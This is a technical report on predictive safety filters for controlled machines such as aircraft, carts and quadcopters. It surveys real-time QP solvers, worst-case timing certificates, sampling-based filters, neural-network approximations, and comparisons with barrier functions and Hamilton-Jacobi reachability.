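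For such an aircraft, the terminal set can be a holding pattern instead of a state of rest. At 25 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, a full level turn has a radius of about 110 metres and takes about 28 seconds. The backup plan must bring the aircraft into a circle that is clear of terrain and other aircraft, at a safe speed and altitude, and the terminal controller then keeps it there.

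Wind makes the set harder to design. If the controller holds only the speed and bank angle, a steady wind of 5 metres per second carries the circle about 140 metres downwind on every lap. The terminal controller must therefore correct for the wind, or the designer must reserve enough clear airspace for the drift. Fuel is also limited, so a holding pattern is a valid terminal set only while the aircraft has enough left to reach a runway. The filter therefore has to include fuel in the state and eventually require a plan that ends in a landing.

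## Solving the optimization within the control period

A fallback can compensate for an occasional late solution, but if the solver is late most of the time, the machine mainly follows old plans and the agent has little influence. The designer therefore has to fit the whole optimization into one control period, which may be 50 milliseconds for an aircraft but only 150 microseconds for an electric motor.

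The computing time is roughly the number of solver iterations times the number of operations per iteration, divided by the processor's speed. The number of operations per iteration depends on the horizon N and the numbers of state variables n, inputs m and constraints. The number of iterations depends on the solver and on whether the problem is convex. If the problem is convex, any locally optimal plan is also globally optimal.

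### A linear filter as a quadratic program

If the model and constraints are linear and the terminal set is a polytope, the nominal filter is a quadratic program (QP), which minimizes a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) write this program with the planned inputs as the only unknowns, which is possible because the model gives every planned state in terms of the measured state and the earlier inputs.

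For the cart at (5, 2) with N = 3, the planned positions are 7, 9 + u_0 and 11 + 2u_0 + u_1, and the final velocity is 2 + u_0 + u_1 + u_2. The filter minimizes (u_L − u_0)² while keeping the positions at or below 10, the final velocity at zero and each input between −1 and 1. In general, the program has Nm unknowns. It has one inequality for every state and input limit at every step, and further inequalities describe the terminal set. An ellipsoidal terminal set adds a quadratic constraint, which requires a more general solver.

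The objective contains only u_0, but many solvers need an objective that curves in every direction, so Yin and colleagues add a small penalty ε on the squares of the other inputs. This biases the filter slightly. If ε is 0.001 and the agent proposes a safe input of 0 at (5, 2), the filter applies about −0.001, because braking a little now reduces the penalty on braking later. An engineer counting interventions needs to ignore changes this small.

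### The cost of one iteration

Many solvers spend most of each iteration solving a system of linear equations. With the states eliminated, the system has about Nm unknowns, nearly all of them linked to each other, and solving it takes about (Nm)³ operations. If the states remain as unknowns, the system is larger, but each state is linked only to the steps just before and after it. A solver can then work backwards from the end of the plan, one step at a time, using matrices with at most n + m rows, which takes about N(n + m)³ operations.

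For n = 6, m = 2 and N = 60, the stage-by-stage method needs about 31,000 operations and elimination about 1.7 million, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the horizon doubles the stage-by-stage count and multiplies the elimination count by eight. Elimination can need fewer operations when the horizon is short, and for this machine the two counts are equal at N = 8.

In *EIQP*, Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) measured how quickly solution time grows with the horizon after elimination. They used an ordinary predictive controller for a simulated F-16 aircraft with four state variables, two inputs and a control period of 50 milliseconds. On an Apple M4 desktop processor, each problem took 8.7 milliseconds with a horizon of 10 steps, 47.6 milliseconds with 20 and 86.3 milliseconds with 25.

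The longer horizons also caused small constraint violations, because elimination made the equations increasingly sensitive to numerical error. A stricter tolerance would have removed the violations but taken longer still. Wu and colleagues recommend 10 steps for this processor, although 20 would have met the deadline.

### What each family of solvers offers a filter

Interior-point methods replace each inequality with a penalty that rises steeply near the limit, then weaken the penalty in stages so that the plan can move closer to the limit. Each iteration takes a lot of computation, but Wu and colleagues say that fewer than 50 are usually needed. The fast versions in common use have no convergence proof and can diverge on some problems.

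Active-set methods search for the constraints that hold with equality at the solution. The solver starts with an initial guess of this set, treats the constraints in it as equations, and adds or drops one constraint at a time until it reaches the optimum. This is often fast for small and medium problems, but in the worst case the number of iterations grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

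*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) analyses a primal active-set method that is particularly useful for a filter. The method starts from a plan that satisfies every constraint, and the plan at each later iteration does too. The filter can therefore stop the method at any time and still have a valid plan.

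Operator-splitting methods, such as the one used by the solver OSQP, alternate between finding the best plan without the limits and moving that plan back within them. A correction term gradually brings the two plans together. The equations have the same matrix at every iteration, so the solver can do the slowest step, factoring the matrix, only once. Until the two plans agree, neither satisfies both the model and the limits, so if the solver stops early, its plan may well fail the filter's final check.

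In *TinyMPC* (2023), Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues adapted operator splitting to microcontrollers. Their solver works backwards through the plan using matrices computed before the machine runs, so only matrix-vector multiplications remain. On random problems on a 600-megahertz microcontroller, it was up to 8.85 times as fast as OSQP. With four inputs and 10 steps, OSQP ran out of memory at 16 state variables, while TinyMPC still fitted at 32.

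The savings depend on assumptions that make the method less general. *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC* (2024) lists them: a fixed linear model, the same cost weights at every step, and a feedback gain close to the infinite-horizon one. A safety filter violates the assumption about the weights because its objective treats u_0 differently from later inputs. This looks fixable with one extra set of stored matrices for the first step, since the backward calculation reaches that step last.

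A solver must also detect when no feasible plan exists. Wu and colleagues generated 100 infeasible problems at each of several levels of numerical difficulty. Their solver, EIQP, detected all of them, while OSQP and MATLAB's quadprog missed some.

A report of infeasibility can also reveal a design error. In one simulation by Yin and colleagues, OSQP reported that a standard predictive filter had no feasible plan, on a system with the same dynamics as the cart. They attribute this to the limited horizon, but the feasibility proof rules out infeasibility for any horizon if the model is exact, the terminal set is valid and the first problem has a solution. Either one of those conditions did not hold or the solver was wrong.

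### Starting from the last backup plan

Consecutive problems are usually similar, so the solver can start from the shifted backup plan, which is called warm starting. For the cart at (7, 2), this plan is already optimal, and the solver only has to confirm that.

Active-set methods benefit most from warm starting because they can also reuse the list of active constraints. Interior-point methods benefit less because they work best from a point well inside the constraints, and a backup plan often lies on the constraint boundaries. EIQP doesn't benefit because it always starts from the same point.

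Warm starting reduces the average solve time but may not help in the worst case. An agent can switch from full braking to full throttle in one step, and the best new plan may then have little in common with the old one.

### Nonlinear models and the real-time iteration

Sequential quadratic programming turns a nonlinear problem into a series of QPs. The solver starts from a guessed plan, replaces the dynamics and constraints with linear approximations around it, and solves the resulting QP. It then uses the solution as the next guess and repeats these steps until the plan stops changing. The number of iterations is generally unknown beforehand.

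The real-time iteration performs only one round per control period. The machine applies the first input of the resulting plan, and the next round starts from the shifted plan and the new measurement. Running a single round makes the computing time much more predictable, but the plan may violate the true constraints.

Suppose the car's sideways acceleration in the bend, which grows with the square of its speed v, is limited so that v² ≤ 225, or at most 15 metres per second. If the guessed plan enters the bend at 20 metres per second, the linear approximation of this constraint is 400 + 40(v − 20) ≤ 225, which allows speeds up to 15.6 metres per second. A second round would lower this to 15.01, but the real-time iteration stops after one round.

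In ordinary MPC, such errors tend to shrink over the next few periods as the guess improves. In a filter, they have less time to shrink because the objective changes whenever the agent's command does. The filter should therefore simulate the new plan on the full nonlinear model before accepting it.

### Average time and worst-case time

*Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) lists a low average computing time and a worst-case time below the sampling period as requirements for using MPC in production. Testing gives a good estimate of the average but can badly underestimate the worst case. When Arnström and Axehill randomly sampled problems for another controller of the F-16 model, they found at most 14 iterations for a primal active-set method and 15 for a dual one, but the true maximums were 21 and 24.

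In 2011, Richter, Jones and Morari published an early certificate for the fast gradient method. The method moves the planned inputs in a direction that lowers the objective, then sets any input past its limit back to that limit. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy can be calculated beforehand from the curvature of the objective.

This certificate is poorly suited to safety filters. *A State-Dependent Updating Period For Certified Real-Time Model Predictive Control* (2015) explains that the early bounds covered only simple constraints, for which returning to the permitted set is easy. Separate limits on each input are simple in this sense, but state limits and terminal sets are not, because they tie the inputs together. The paper extends the bounds to general constraints.

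*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) notes that the method needs an objective that curves in every direction. A filter therefore needs the small penalty ε. If ε is 0.001, the curvature in some directions is 1,000 times that in others. The number of steps grows roughly with the square root of this ratio.

Arnström and Axehill's certificate covers state and terminal constraints too. In a linear filter, the QP changes only with the measured state and the proposed input. Their method traces every sequence of steps the active-set solver could take and divides the possible states and proposed inputs into regions that share the same sequence. The longest sequence gives the exact worst case. For the aircraft, the analysis of the primal method produced 41,971 regions and took about nine minutes.

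A limit on iterations must still be converted into a limit on time. In *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023) timed one problem from each region on the microcontroller that would run the controller. For a pendulum on a cart with a horizon of 10 steps, this meant solving 89,149 problems, which took about ten minutes. A million random problems then took exactly the predicted number of processor cycles. A commercial program that analyses code without running it gave a bound 40 times too high.

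The result holds only if the processor starts from a known state, nothing interrupts the solver, and its instructions depend only on the active constraints. The number of regions to analyze also grows quickly, from 2,003 for 6 steps to about 1.5 million for 14. That example had only input limits, so a filter with state and terminal constraints could have many more regions.

### A fixed number of iterations

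EIQP avoids this analysis by always performing the same number of iterations for a problem of a given size. With n inequality constraints, including a sign constraint on every unknown, and tolerance ε, the number is

log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)),

rounded up. (Here n and ε are unrelated to the number of states and the small penalty.) For 80 constraints and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, this gives 485 iterations for every problem, easy or hard, whereas a practical interior-point method would probably need fewer than 50. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (2025) acknowledges that earlier certified methods of this type are typically slower than the best uncertified solvers, and proposes a faster one for problems with only upper and lower limits on each variable.

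Wu and colleagues reject the simpler option of stopping any solver after a fixed number of iterations, because the quality of the solution would vary. This objection is serious for a controller but matters less for a filter that checks each plan and keeps a valid backup.

They also say that one timing run gives the execution time for all problems of the same size. This is too optimistic for an ordinary computer, where memory caches and other programs affect the time. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (2025) limits execution-time certificates to processors with predictable timing. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a bound on the number of operations does not establish a worst-case time until someone has analysed the compiled program.

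None of these certificates covers a nonconvex problem as a whole. Arnström and Axehill's regions depend on the QP's matrices staying fixed, but a nonlinear filter computes new ones at every step. EIQP's iteration count depends only on the problem's size, so its certificate still holds for each QP in a real-time iteration. *An Execution-time-certified Riccati-based IPM Algorithm for RTI-based Input-constrained NMPC* (2024) provides a certified solver for such QPs when only the inputs are constrained. But solving one approximation on time does not guarantee that its plan satisfies the true constraints, and if the approximation has no solution, the original problem may still have one.

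The 2026 Koopman paper instead approximates the nonlinear model with a linear one that has more variables, so the optimization becomes a single QP. A safety filter built this way would need a margin for the approximation error.

Even when the solver finishes on time, the machine moves during the computation. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) address this delay for a filter based on barrier functions. They fix the time at which a new input takes effect, hold the previous input until then, and leave enough safety margin for the delay. A predictive filter can instead plan from the state that the model predicts for the time the new input takes effect, provided the agent proposes its command early enough.

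### Times on real processors

The table gives computing times for controllers and for filters based on barrier functions.

| Program | Processor | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter for a motor, from *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* | Motor drive | At most 28.04 microseconds |
| Barrier-function controller for a car's cruise control, from Wu and colleagues | Apple M4 | 65 microseconds on average |
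| Predictive controller for a 27-gram drone, 15 steps, from Alavilli and colleagues | 168-megahertz ARM Cortex-M4 | Under 2 milliseconds |
| Predictive controller for a pendulum, 14 steps, from Arnström and colleagues | ARM Cortex-M4 | At most 322,566 cycles |

At 100 megahertz, 322,566 cycles would take 3.2 milliseconds. The motor filter is fast partly because it uses a solution computed in advance. The drone's solver needed at most seven iterations while the drone followed a figure-eight path. Avoiding a moving stick took far more iterations because constraints kept switching between active and inactive. Alavilli and colleagues lowered the control rate from 500 to 100 hertz for that task. A safety filter faces similar conditions whenever its agent operates near a limit.

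Yin and colleagues counted 1.0 to 2.6 million arithmetic operations per step for a standard predictive filter on three small systems. A processor that performs 100 million operations per second would need 10 to 26 milliseconds per step. *NMPCM* (2025) presents a way to run predictive control with nonlinear models on microcontrollers, using automatically generated code and a good initial guess.

### Sampling plans instead of optimizing them

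Solvers that rely on derivatives struggle when a constraint jumps or when obstacles split the safe plans into separate groups. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, avoid the optimization by simulating many random plans:

1. The filter uses the model to predict the next state if the machine applies u_L.
2. From that state, it simulates N randomly chosen input sequences. (In this method, N is the number of samples and not the horizon.)
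3. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter applies u_L and stores the sequence with the largest safety margin.
4. If none is safe, it applies the next input of the stored sequence.

The filter either accepts a command or replaces it completely, so it does not search for the closest safe input. If every sampled sequence ends in a safe invariant set, such as the robot at rest, the usual shifted-plan proof applies for any number of samples.

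The number of samples affects how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily. Park and colleagues prove that with

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

samples, an intervention implies, with confidence 1 − β, that a new random sequence would be safe with probability at most ε. For β = 10⁻¹⁶, they use 379 samples for ε = 0.2, 757 for 0.1 and 7,569 for 0.01.

A simpler argument gives a smaller number of samples. If a random sequence is safe with probability above ε, the probability that none of N independent samples is safe is below (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.1, 350 samples bring this below 10⁻¹⁶.

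The guarantee is relative to the distribution the filter samples from. If nearly all the samples pass an obstacle on the left and the only safe route is on the right, the filter can block a safe command and still satisfy the bound. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To cover several routes, they adjust 12 candidate plans over five rounds, using a term that pushes the plans apart, and then sample around them.

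They compared this with sampling around a single average plan, using a simulated robot among obstacles. The table shows the number of positions on a fine grid at which each filter intervened.

| Samples | Several candidate plans | Single average plan |
|---|---|---|
| 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Using twenty times as many samples reduced interventions by less than 4 percent, while using several candidates reduced them by about 19 percent. In a full run, the robot reached its goal with several candidates but got stuck with a single average plan.

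Park and colleagues also tested their filter on simulated vehicles at an intersection without traffic lights. A learned controller caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 test cases with three, four and five vehicles, respectively. The filter prevented all the collisions but intervened in 8, 21 and 38 percent of cases, some of which would have been safe without it.

The paper reports no computing times. With 757 samples and a horizon of 67 steps, each decision requires about 50,000 simulated steps, plus those needed to adjust the candidates. The samples are independent, so a graphics processor could simulate them in parallel, but a small microcontroller would probably have difficulty finishing within the control period.

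## Precomputed and neural-network versions of the filter

If the processor is too slow to solve the optimization in every control period, a designer can do most of the computing before the machine runs. The result may be a table of formulas or a neural network. The main difficulty is showing that the precomputed filter is still safe.

### Storing the solution as a table

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) note that for linear systems, engineers can solve the MPC problem offline and obtain an explicit control law, an approach called explicit MPC. Once we know which constraints are active, meaning that they hold with equality at the solution, we can find the best plan by solving a set of linear equations. The applied input is then an affine function of the problem's data (a weighted sum plus a constant), and the same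 formula applies throughout the region where the same constraints are active. At run time, the computer only has to find the region and evaluate its formula.

For the cart with a speed limit of 4 and the largest safe set as its terminal set, the one-step filter has only six regions. If the proposed input u_L is between −1 and 1, the filter applies the smallest of

u_L, 4 − v, 10 − p − 2v, (11 − p − 3v)/2, (13 − p − 4v)/3 and (16 − p − 5v)/4.

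At (5, 2), with u_L = 1, these values are 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0.25, so the filter applies 0, the same input the optimization gave.

Most tables are much larger. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) assigns a region to every subset of the constraints, although many may be empty. Thirty constraints have more than a billion subsets. If the plan has four unknowns, at most four independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 31,931 candidate subsets. Doubling the horizon, to eight unknowns and 60 constraints, raises the number to about 3 billion.

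A filter is also harder to tabulate than an ordinary controller because its output depends on the proposed input as well as the state. With ten values per variable, a grid over six state variables has a million points, and one that also covers two proposed inputs has 100 million.

If the machine has only one input and the problem is convex, the designer can avoid the extra dimension. The safe inputs at each state then form an interval, so the table needs only its two ends, and the filter moves u_L to the nearer end if it lies outside. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) identifies filters for which a similar clipping rule works with several inputs and needs no table of regions. The extra dimension is also unnecessary if the proposed input comes from a known, fixed linear controller, though a learning agent's policy is not fixed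 and is usually nonlinear. For such a controller, *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) writes the filtered system as a set of affine systems, each valid in its own region of the state space.

Designers can also approximate the filter with a formula. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) does this for systems that switch between linear models, such as a pendulum that hits an elastic wall, using only basic arithmetic and minimum and maximum operations. In one test, the approximation reduced computing time by up to two orders of magnitude, with tracking errors comparable to the exact filter's. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* describes a method for linear systems that computes a safe set and a filter by solving a single linear program offline. The resulting filter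 may intervene more often and more strongly than the version that optimizes online.

### Why a network may fail to copy the filter

A neural network can learn from solved examples, which avoids having to list the regions. But *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* notes that the filter's output is in general discontinuous and may have several equally good values, so a continuous approximation can have arbitrarily large errors.

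Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle, and every steering angle between −5 and 5 degrees leads to a collision. If the agent proposes −1 degree, the filter steers at −5, and if it proposes 1 degree, the filter steers at 5. A network with a continuous output cannot reproduce this jump, so for some proposal in between it outputs 0 and steers the car straight into the obstacle. More training narrows the range of proposals that lead to a collision but cannot eliminate it. Convex problems do not have such jumps, because the safe inputs at each state form a single connected set.

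### Testing the network's error on sample runs

Hertneck and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an MPC controller rather than a filter. They treated the network's error as a disturbance on the input and designed the controller to tolerate any input error up to a bound η. To do this, they tightened the constraints along the plan by the same rule that Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter uses. After training the network, they tested whether its error stayed below η.

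Their example was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and a coolant flow between 0 and 2. They allowed the network an error of η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the input range. This allowance still shrinks the limits by about 27 percent by the end of the 180-step plan. A cruder tightening method would have required an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

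The test started the reactor from random states and let the network control it. A run counted as a success if the network's input stayed within η of the MPC input at every step until the reactor reached the terminal set. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed success rate is likely to be from the true one. For p independent runs, the probability that the two differ by at least ε is at most

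2 exp(−2pε²).

To estimate the rate to within 1 percentage point with 99 percent confidence, the designer sets both ε and this expression to 0.01, which gives about 26,500 runs. The runs must be independent, so the designer cannot count each step of a run as a separate sample.

Hertneck and colleagues used 34,980 runs, of which 99.87 percent succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin ε of 0.87 percentage points, so they could claim a true success rate of at least 99 percent with 99 percent confidence. This bound is conservative when failures are rare. An exact calculation for roughly 45 failures in 34,980 runs would put the true failure rate below about 0.2 percent at the same confidence.

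The training data consisted of 1.6 million solved problems, and the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The trained network needed 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the optimization.

The result still allows up to 1 percent of runs to fail the test, although a failed run does not necessarily violate a constraint. It also applies only to starting states drawn uniformly from the feasible set, as in the test. Runs of a reactor that usually starts near a limit could fail more often.

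For a filter, the test would have to sample the agent's proposals too. As a learning agent changes its policy, its later proposals may come from a different distribution, and it may spend much of its time in the rare states where the network is wrong.

The guarantee weakens further if the designer trains and tests another network each time one fails. With ten attempts allowed at 99 percent confidence each, the chance of eventually accepting a bad network could be as high as 10 percent. The designer can avoid this by using a stricter confidence level for each attempt.

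### Bounds that hold for every state

Some methods replace the statistical claim with a bound on the network's error that holds for all states. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives conditions under which a network is guaranteed to meet a prescribed error bound. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the state.

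Testing a neural network on a grid of states can bound its difference from the exact filter over the whole state space. Suppose the changes in the two outputs add up to at most 10 times the change in the state. If the outputs differ by 0.0025 at a tested state, they differ by at most 0.005 at every state within 0.00025 of it. If each variable has a range of one unit, the grid needs 2,000 values per variable, which is 4 million points for two variables and about 10³³ for ten. This assumption fails if the exact filter's output jumps.

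Another option is to analyse the network's structure. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise affine, like the table in explicit MPC, so a verifier can check it region by region. The number of regions again limits the method to fairly small networks. With 100 units, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units, although many never occur.

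*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) formally verifies a ReLU network that marks a set as invariant under a fixed backup controller. At each step, the filter predicts the next state and uses the network to check whether the agent's command is safe, without any optimization. The verification uses a second ReLU network in place of the true dynamics, so the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the second network is accurate.

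### Checking each plan before using it

A filter does not need an accurate network if it can detect the network's mistakes. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, trained a network to produce the whole sequence of N planned inputs instead of only the first. Their controller then works as follows:

1. It simulates the network's plan on the model and checks every constraint, including the terminal set.
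2. If the plan passes and costs no more than the stored plan, the controller adopts it. Otherwise, it keeps the stored plan.
3. It applies the first input of the chosen plan, removes it, and appends the terminal controller's input. The result is the stored plan for the next step.

The shifted-plan proof assumes that the model is exact and that the controller starts with a valid plan. Under these assumptions, the stored plan is always valid. The constraints hold however inaccurate the network is, because the controller adopts a new plan only after checking it.

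Hose and colleagues tested the method on the reactor and on a simulated quadcopter that had ten state variables and flew near a wall. They trained the network on plans from a controller with tightened constraints so that the network had some room for error.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Network plans that were feasible on new states | 99% | 72% |
| Safe runs without the check | 99.9% | 84.8% |
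| Safe runs with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Time for the network and the check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |

For the reactor, the stored plan was often used because it had a lower objective value, and the network's plan was rarely unsafe. For the quadcopter, the most common reason for using the stored plan was that the network's plan violated a state constraint.

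The method was about four orders of magnitude faster than solving the optimization fully. Hose and colleagues acknowledge that the solver needed many iterations partly because it did not start from a previous plan. A fairer comparison may be with a single solver iteration, which took 2.4 milliseconds for the quadcopter but did not guarantee a feasible plan. Most of the computation had moved offline, where solving 9.6 million problems took 4,100 processor-core hours and training took 37 hours on a graphics processor.

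A safety filter can use the same check without comparing costs. It predicts the state that the agent's proposed input u_L would lead to, and the network generates a backup plan from that state. Because the predicted state is the network's only input, the training data does not have to cover the agent's proposals separately. If the plan passes the check, the filter applies u_L unchanged. If it fails, the filter can apply the next input from the stored plan or test a command between that input and u_L. A poor network makes the filter intervene unnecessarily, and in the worst case the machine follows the stored plan into the terminal set and stays there.

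### Learning the barrier function instead of the input

A network can also learn the predictive barrier function h_PB, which gives the smallest total slack from each state. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that this function is continuous, and so suitable for a network even where the filter's output jumps. The function depends only on the state, so the designer does not have to sample proposed inputs.

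*Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* replaces h_PB with a trained network ĥ. The filter picks the input u closest to u_L for which

ĥ(f(x, u)) − ĥ(x) ≤ −Δ(x),

where Δ(x) is the required decrease. The filter still solves an optimization problem, but only over the next input, however long the original horizon was.

If the network's error is at most ε at every state, the guaranteed decrease in the true slack shrinks by up to 4ε. Comparing two network values can add an error of 2ε, and calculating the largest achievable decrease from the network can add another 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the slack is certain to fall only where the exact method guarantees a decrease of more than 0.04. If ε is small enough, the system therefore converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set. The designer may be able to keep this neighbourhood within the permitted states by tightening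 the original constraints further.

The network was trained on 10.9 million samples and tested on a simulated car with four state variables. The original method averaged 176.5 milliseconds per step. The fastest network version averaged 3.0 milliseconds, about 58 times faster, but its hand-tuned Δ does not guarantee that a solution exists. The version with this guarantee used the same network and averaged 4.6 milliseconds, about 39 times faster than the original.

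Both versions brought the car back within its limits from the starting states shown. With less accurate networks, the car no longer converged to the permitted states. The theorem requires a bound on the largest error, but the study estimated the average error on the training data. The simulations therefore do not establish that the theorem's condition held.

Small errors also cause unnecessary interventions. The true function is zero throughout the safe set, but the network's output is always positive, so it can indicate a violation where none is coming. Didier and Zeilinger's 2024 paper, *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, reduces this problem by giving the function a continuous extension inside the safe set. It also shows how to certify a safe command with one evaluation of the network, so the filter optimizes only when the command fails this check.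 The theory now covers outside disturbances and bounds the distance from the safe set in terms of the disturbances and the learning error. The tests were again simulations, of a linear system and miniature race cars.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* gives a similar guarantee for a network that approximates a barrier function built from a known safe set Ω. If the approximation error is at most ε, the system converges to an ε-neighbourhood of Ω but may leave Ω. The designer certifies ε with a Lipschitz bound and a grid.

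### Learning the optimization problem itself

Yin and colleagues keep the quadratic program but use reinforcement learning to set its constraints. The filter is the agent, and it loses reward for violating constraints and for changing the proposed input. Training adjusts the matrix and the offsets in the program's inequalities. The learned program has only four unknowns and 30 inequalities, and the filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, typically ten. They call the filter model-free because training needs no equations for the machine.

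A test can also prove a trained filter safe. It searches every combination of a state in a chosen set, a proposed input and a corresponding solution of the learned program for one in which the next state leaves the set. If a lower bound on the result shows that no such combination exists, the filter keeps the system in the set. The test needs the machine's linear model and assumes that the solver has converged, which may not happen in ten iterations.

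The test is limited to states where the learned program has a solution, so a designer would have to check separately for states where it has none. Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any of their filters, and the test would not cover their nonlinear cart-pole.

The evidence for safety is therefore experimental. The learned filter had no violations in any reported test on a four-tank water system, the cart-pole, and a cart like the one in this report's examples. Each test consisted of 100 runs, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. On the cart-pole with strong noise, the unfiltered controller violated constraints at 79 percent of steps, and an ordinary network trained the same way violated them at 7 percent.

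The learned filter needed between 21,000 and 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, 36 to 120 times fewer than a standard predictive filter. Yin and colleagues also claim better safety and smaller interventions, but this claim rests partly on tests in which the standard filter failed because its optimization problems were infeasible. In the water-tank tests, where the standard filter worked, neither filter had any violations, and the standard filter's total squared correction was smaller in five of the six tests. With the strongest noise, its total was 9.3, compared with 25.3 for the learned filter.

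### Comparing the methods

The online computing requirements in this table come from tests on different processors and problems, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Guarantee | Offline cost | Online cost | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of regions | Same as the exact filter, for a linear model | Can grow exponentially with the constraints | Finding a region and evaluating a formula | The cart, 2 state variables |
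| Network with a statistical test, Hertneck and colleagues | At least 99% of runs, with 99% confidence | About 500 hours | 3 ms | Reactor, 2 state variables |
| Network with an online check, Hose and colleagues | Every run, if the model is exact and the first plan is valid | 4,100 core-hours and 37 hours of training | 0.21 ms | Quadcopter, 10 state variables |
| Learned barrier function, *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* | Convergence to near the safe set, if the largest error is small enough | 10.9 million samples and about 4 hours of training | 3.0 to 5.3 ms | Car, 4 state variables |
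| Learned quadratic program, Yin and colleagues | Test available for linear models, no certificate reported | Reinforcement learning, time not reported | 21,000 to 60,000 operations | Cart-pole and water tanks, 4 state variables each |

A designer with an adequate model can add the online check to the other learned methods and use a second network to supply the backup plan, so that the safety proof no longer depends on either network's accuracy.

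## Comparison with barrier functions, reachability and backup policies

A predictive safety filter finds its backup plans while the system runs. Other safety filters rely on a safe set computed beforehand, or on a single backup manoeuvre that they simulate at every step. All of them need a set of safe states and a rule for keeping the system inside it. They differ mainly in when and how they find the set.

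### The parts of a safety filter

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes every safety filter as a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that tests the agent's command, and an intervention rule that picks the input to apply. In a predictive safety filter, the fallback is the backup plan, the monitor is the search for a feasible plan, and the intervention rule is to apply the permitted first input closest to the agent's command.

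*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) restates a general theorem that the filtered system stays safe if it starts in a set that the fallback policy keeps invariant, the fallback always passes the monitor in that set, and the filter rejects every command that fails the monitor. The theorem covers any agent because these conditions do not involve the agent.

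Hsu and colleagues call a filter perfect if it passes every command that keeps the next state in the largest safe set. An agent using such a filter can perform as well as the best safe policy, because the filter never blocks a command that this policy would use.

By contrast, the ideal filter of Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues minimizes the total correction over all future time,

∫ ‖u(t) − u_L(t)‖ dt,

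so it may override a safe command now to avoid larger corrections later, as steady braking did for the cart. If the cart's agent keeps proposing +1 forever, the total is infinite whatever the filter does, so a designer who wants to compute an ideal filter usually has to limit the integral to a finite period.

### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set before the machine runs. It starts from a margin l(x), which is positive inside the constraints, zero at the limit and negative outside. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it starts at x and the controller does its best to keep the margin large. In discrete time,

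V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The largest safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. For the cart, l is the distance to the wall, 10 − p. Full braking from (5, 2) stops the cart at 8, so V is 2. From (8, 2) the cart cannot stop before 11, so V is −1 and the state is unsafe.

The calculation accounts for disturbances by assuming that the worst one always occurs. This gives the largest set that is safe against every disturbance within the bound, so the cart avoids the extra braking that a fixed tube required.

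Computing V becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, because a computer usually stores V on a grid that covers the state space. With 50 grid points per variable and four bytes per value, the grid takes up 62 gigabytes for six state variables and 3.1 terabytes for seven. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables.

Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the approximation does not guarantee safety. Derajić trained candidate barrier functions this way for systems with up to 13 state variables.

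### Limiting the approach to the boundary

A control barrier function h also marks a safe set, the states with h(x) ≥ 0, but this set does not have to be the largest one. In continuous time, the filter applies the input closest to u_L that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

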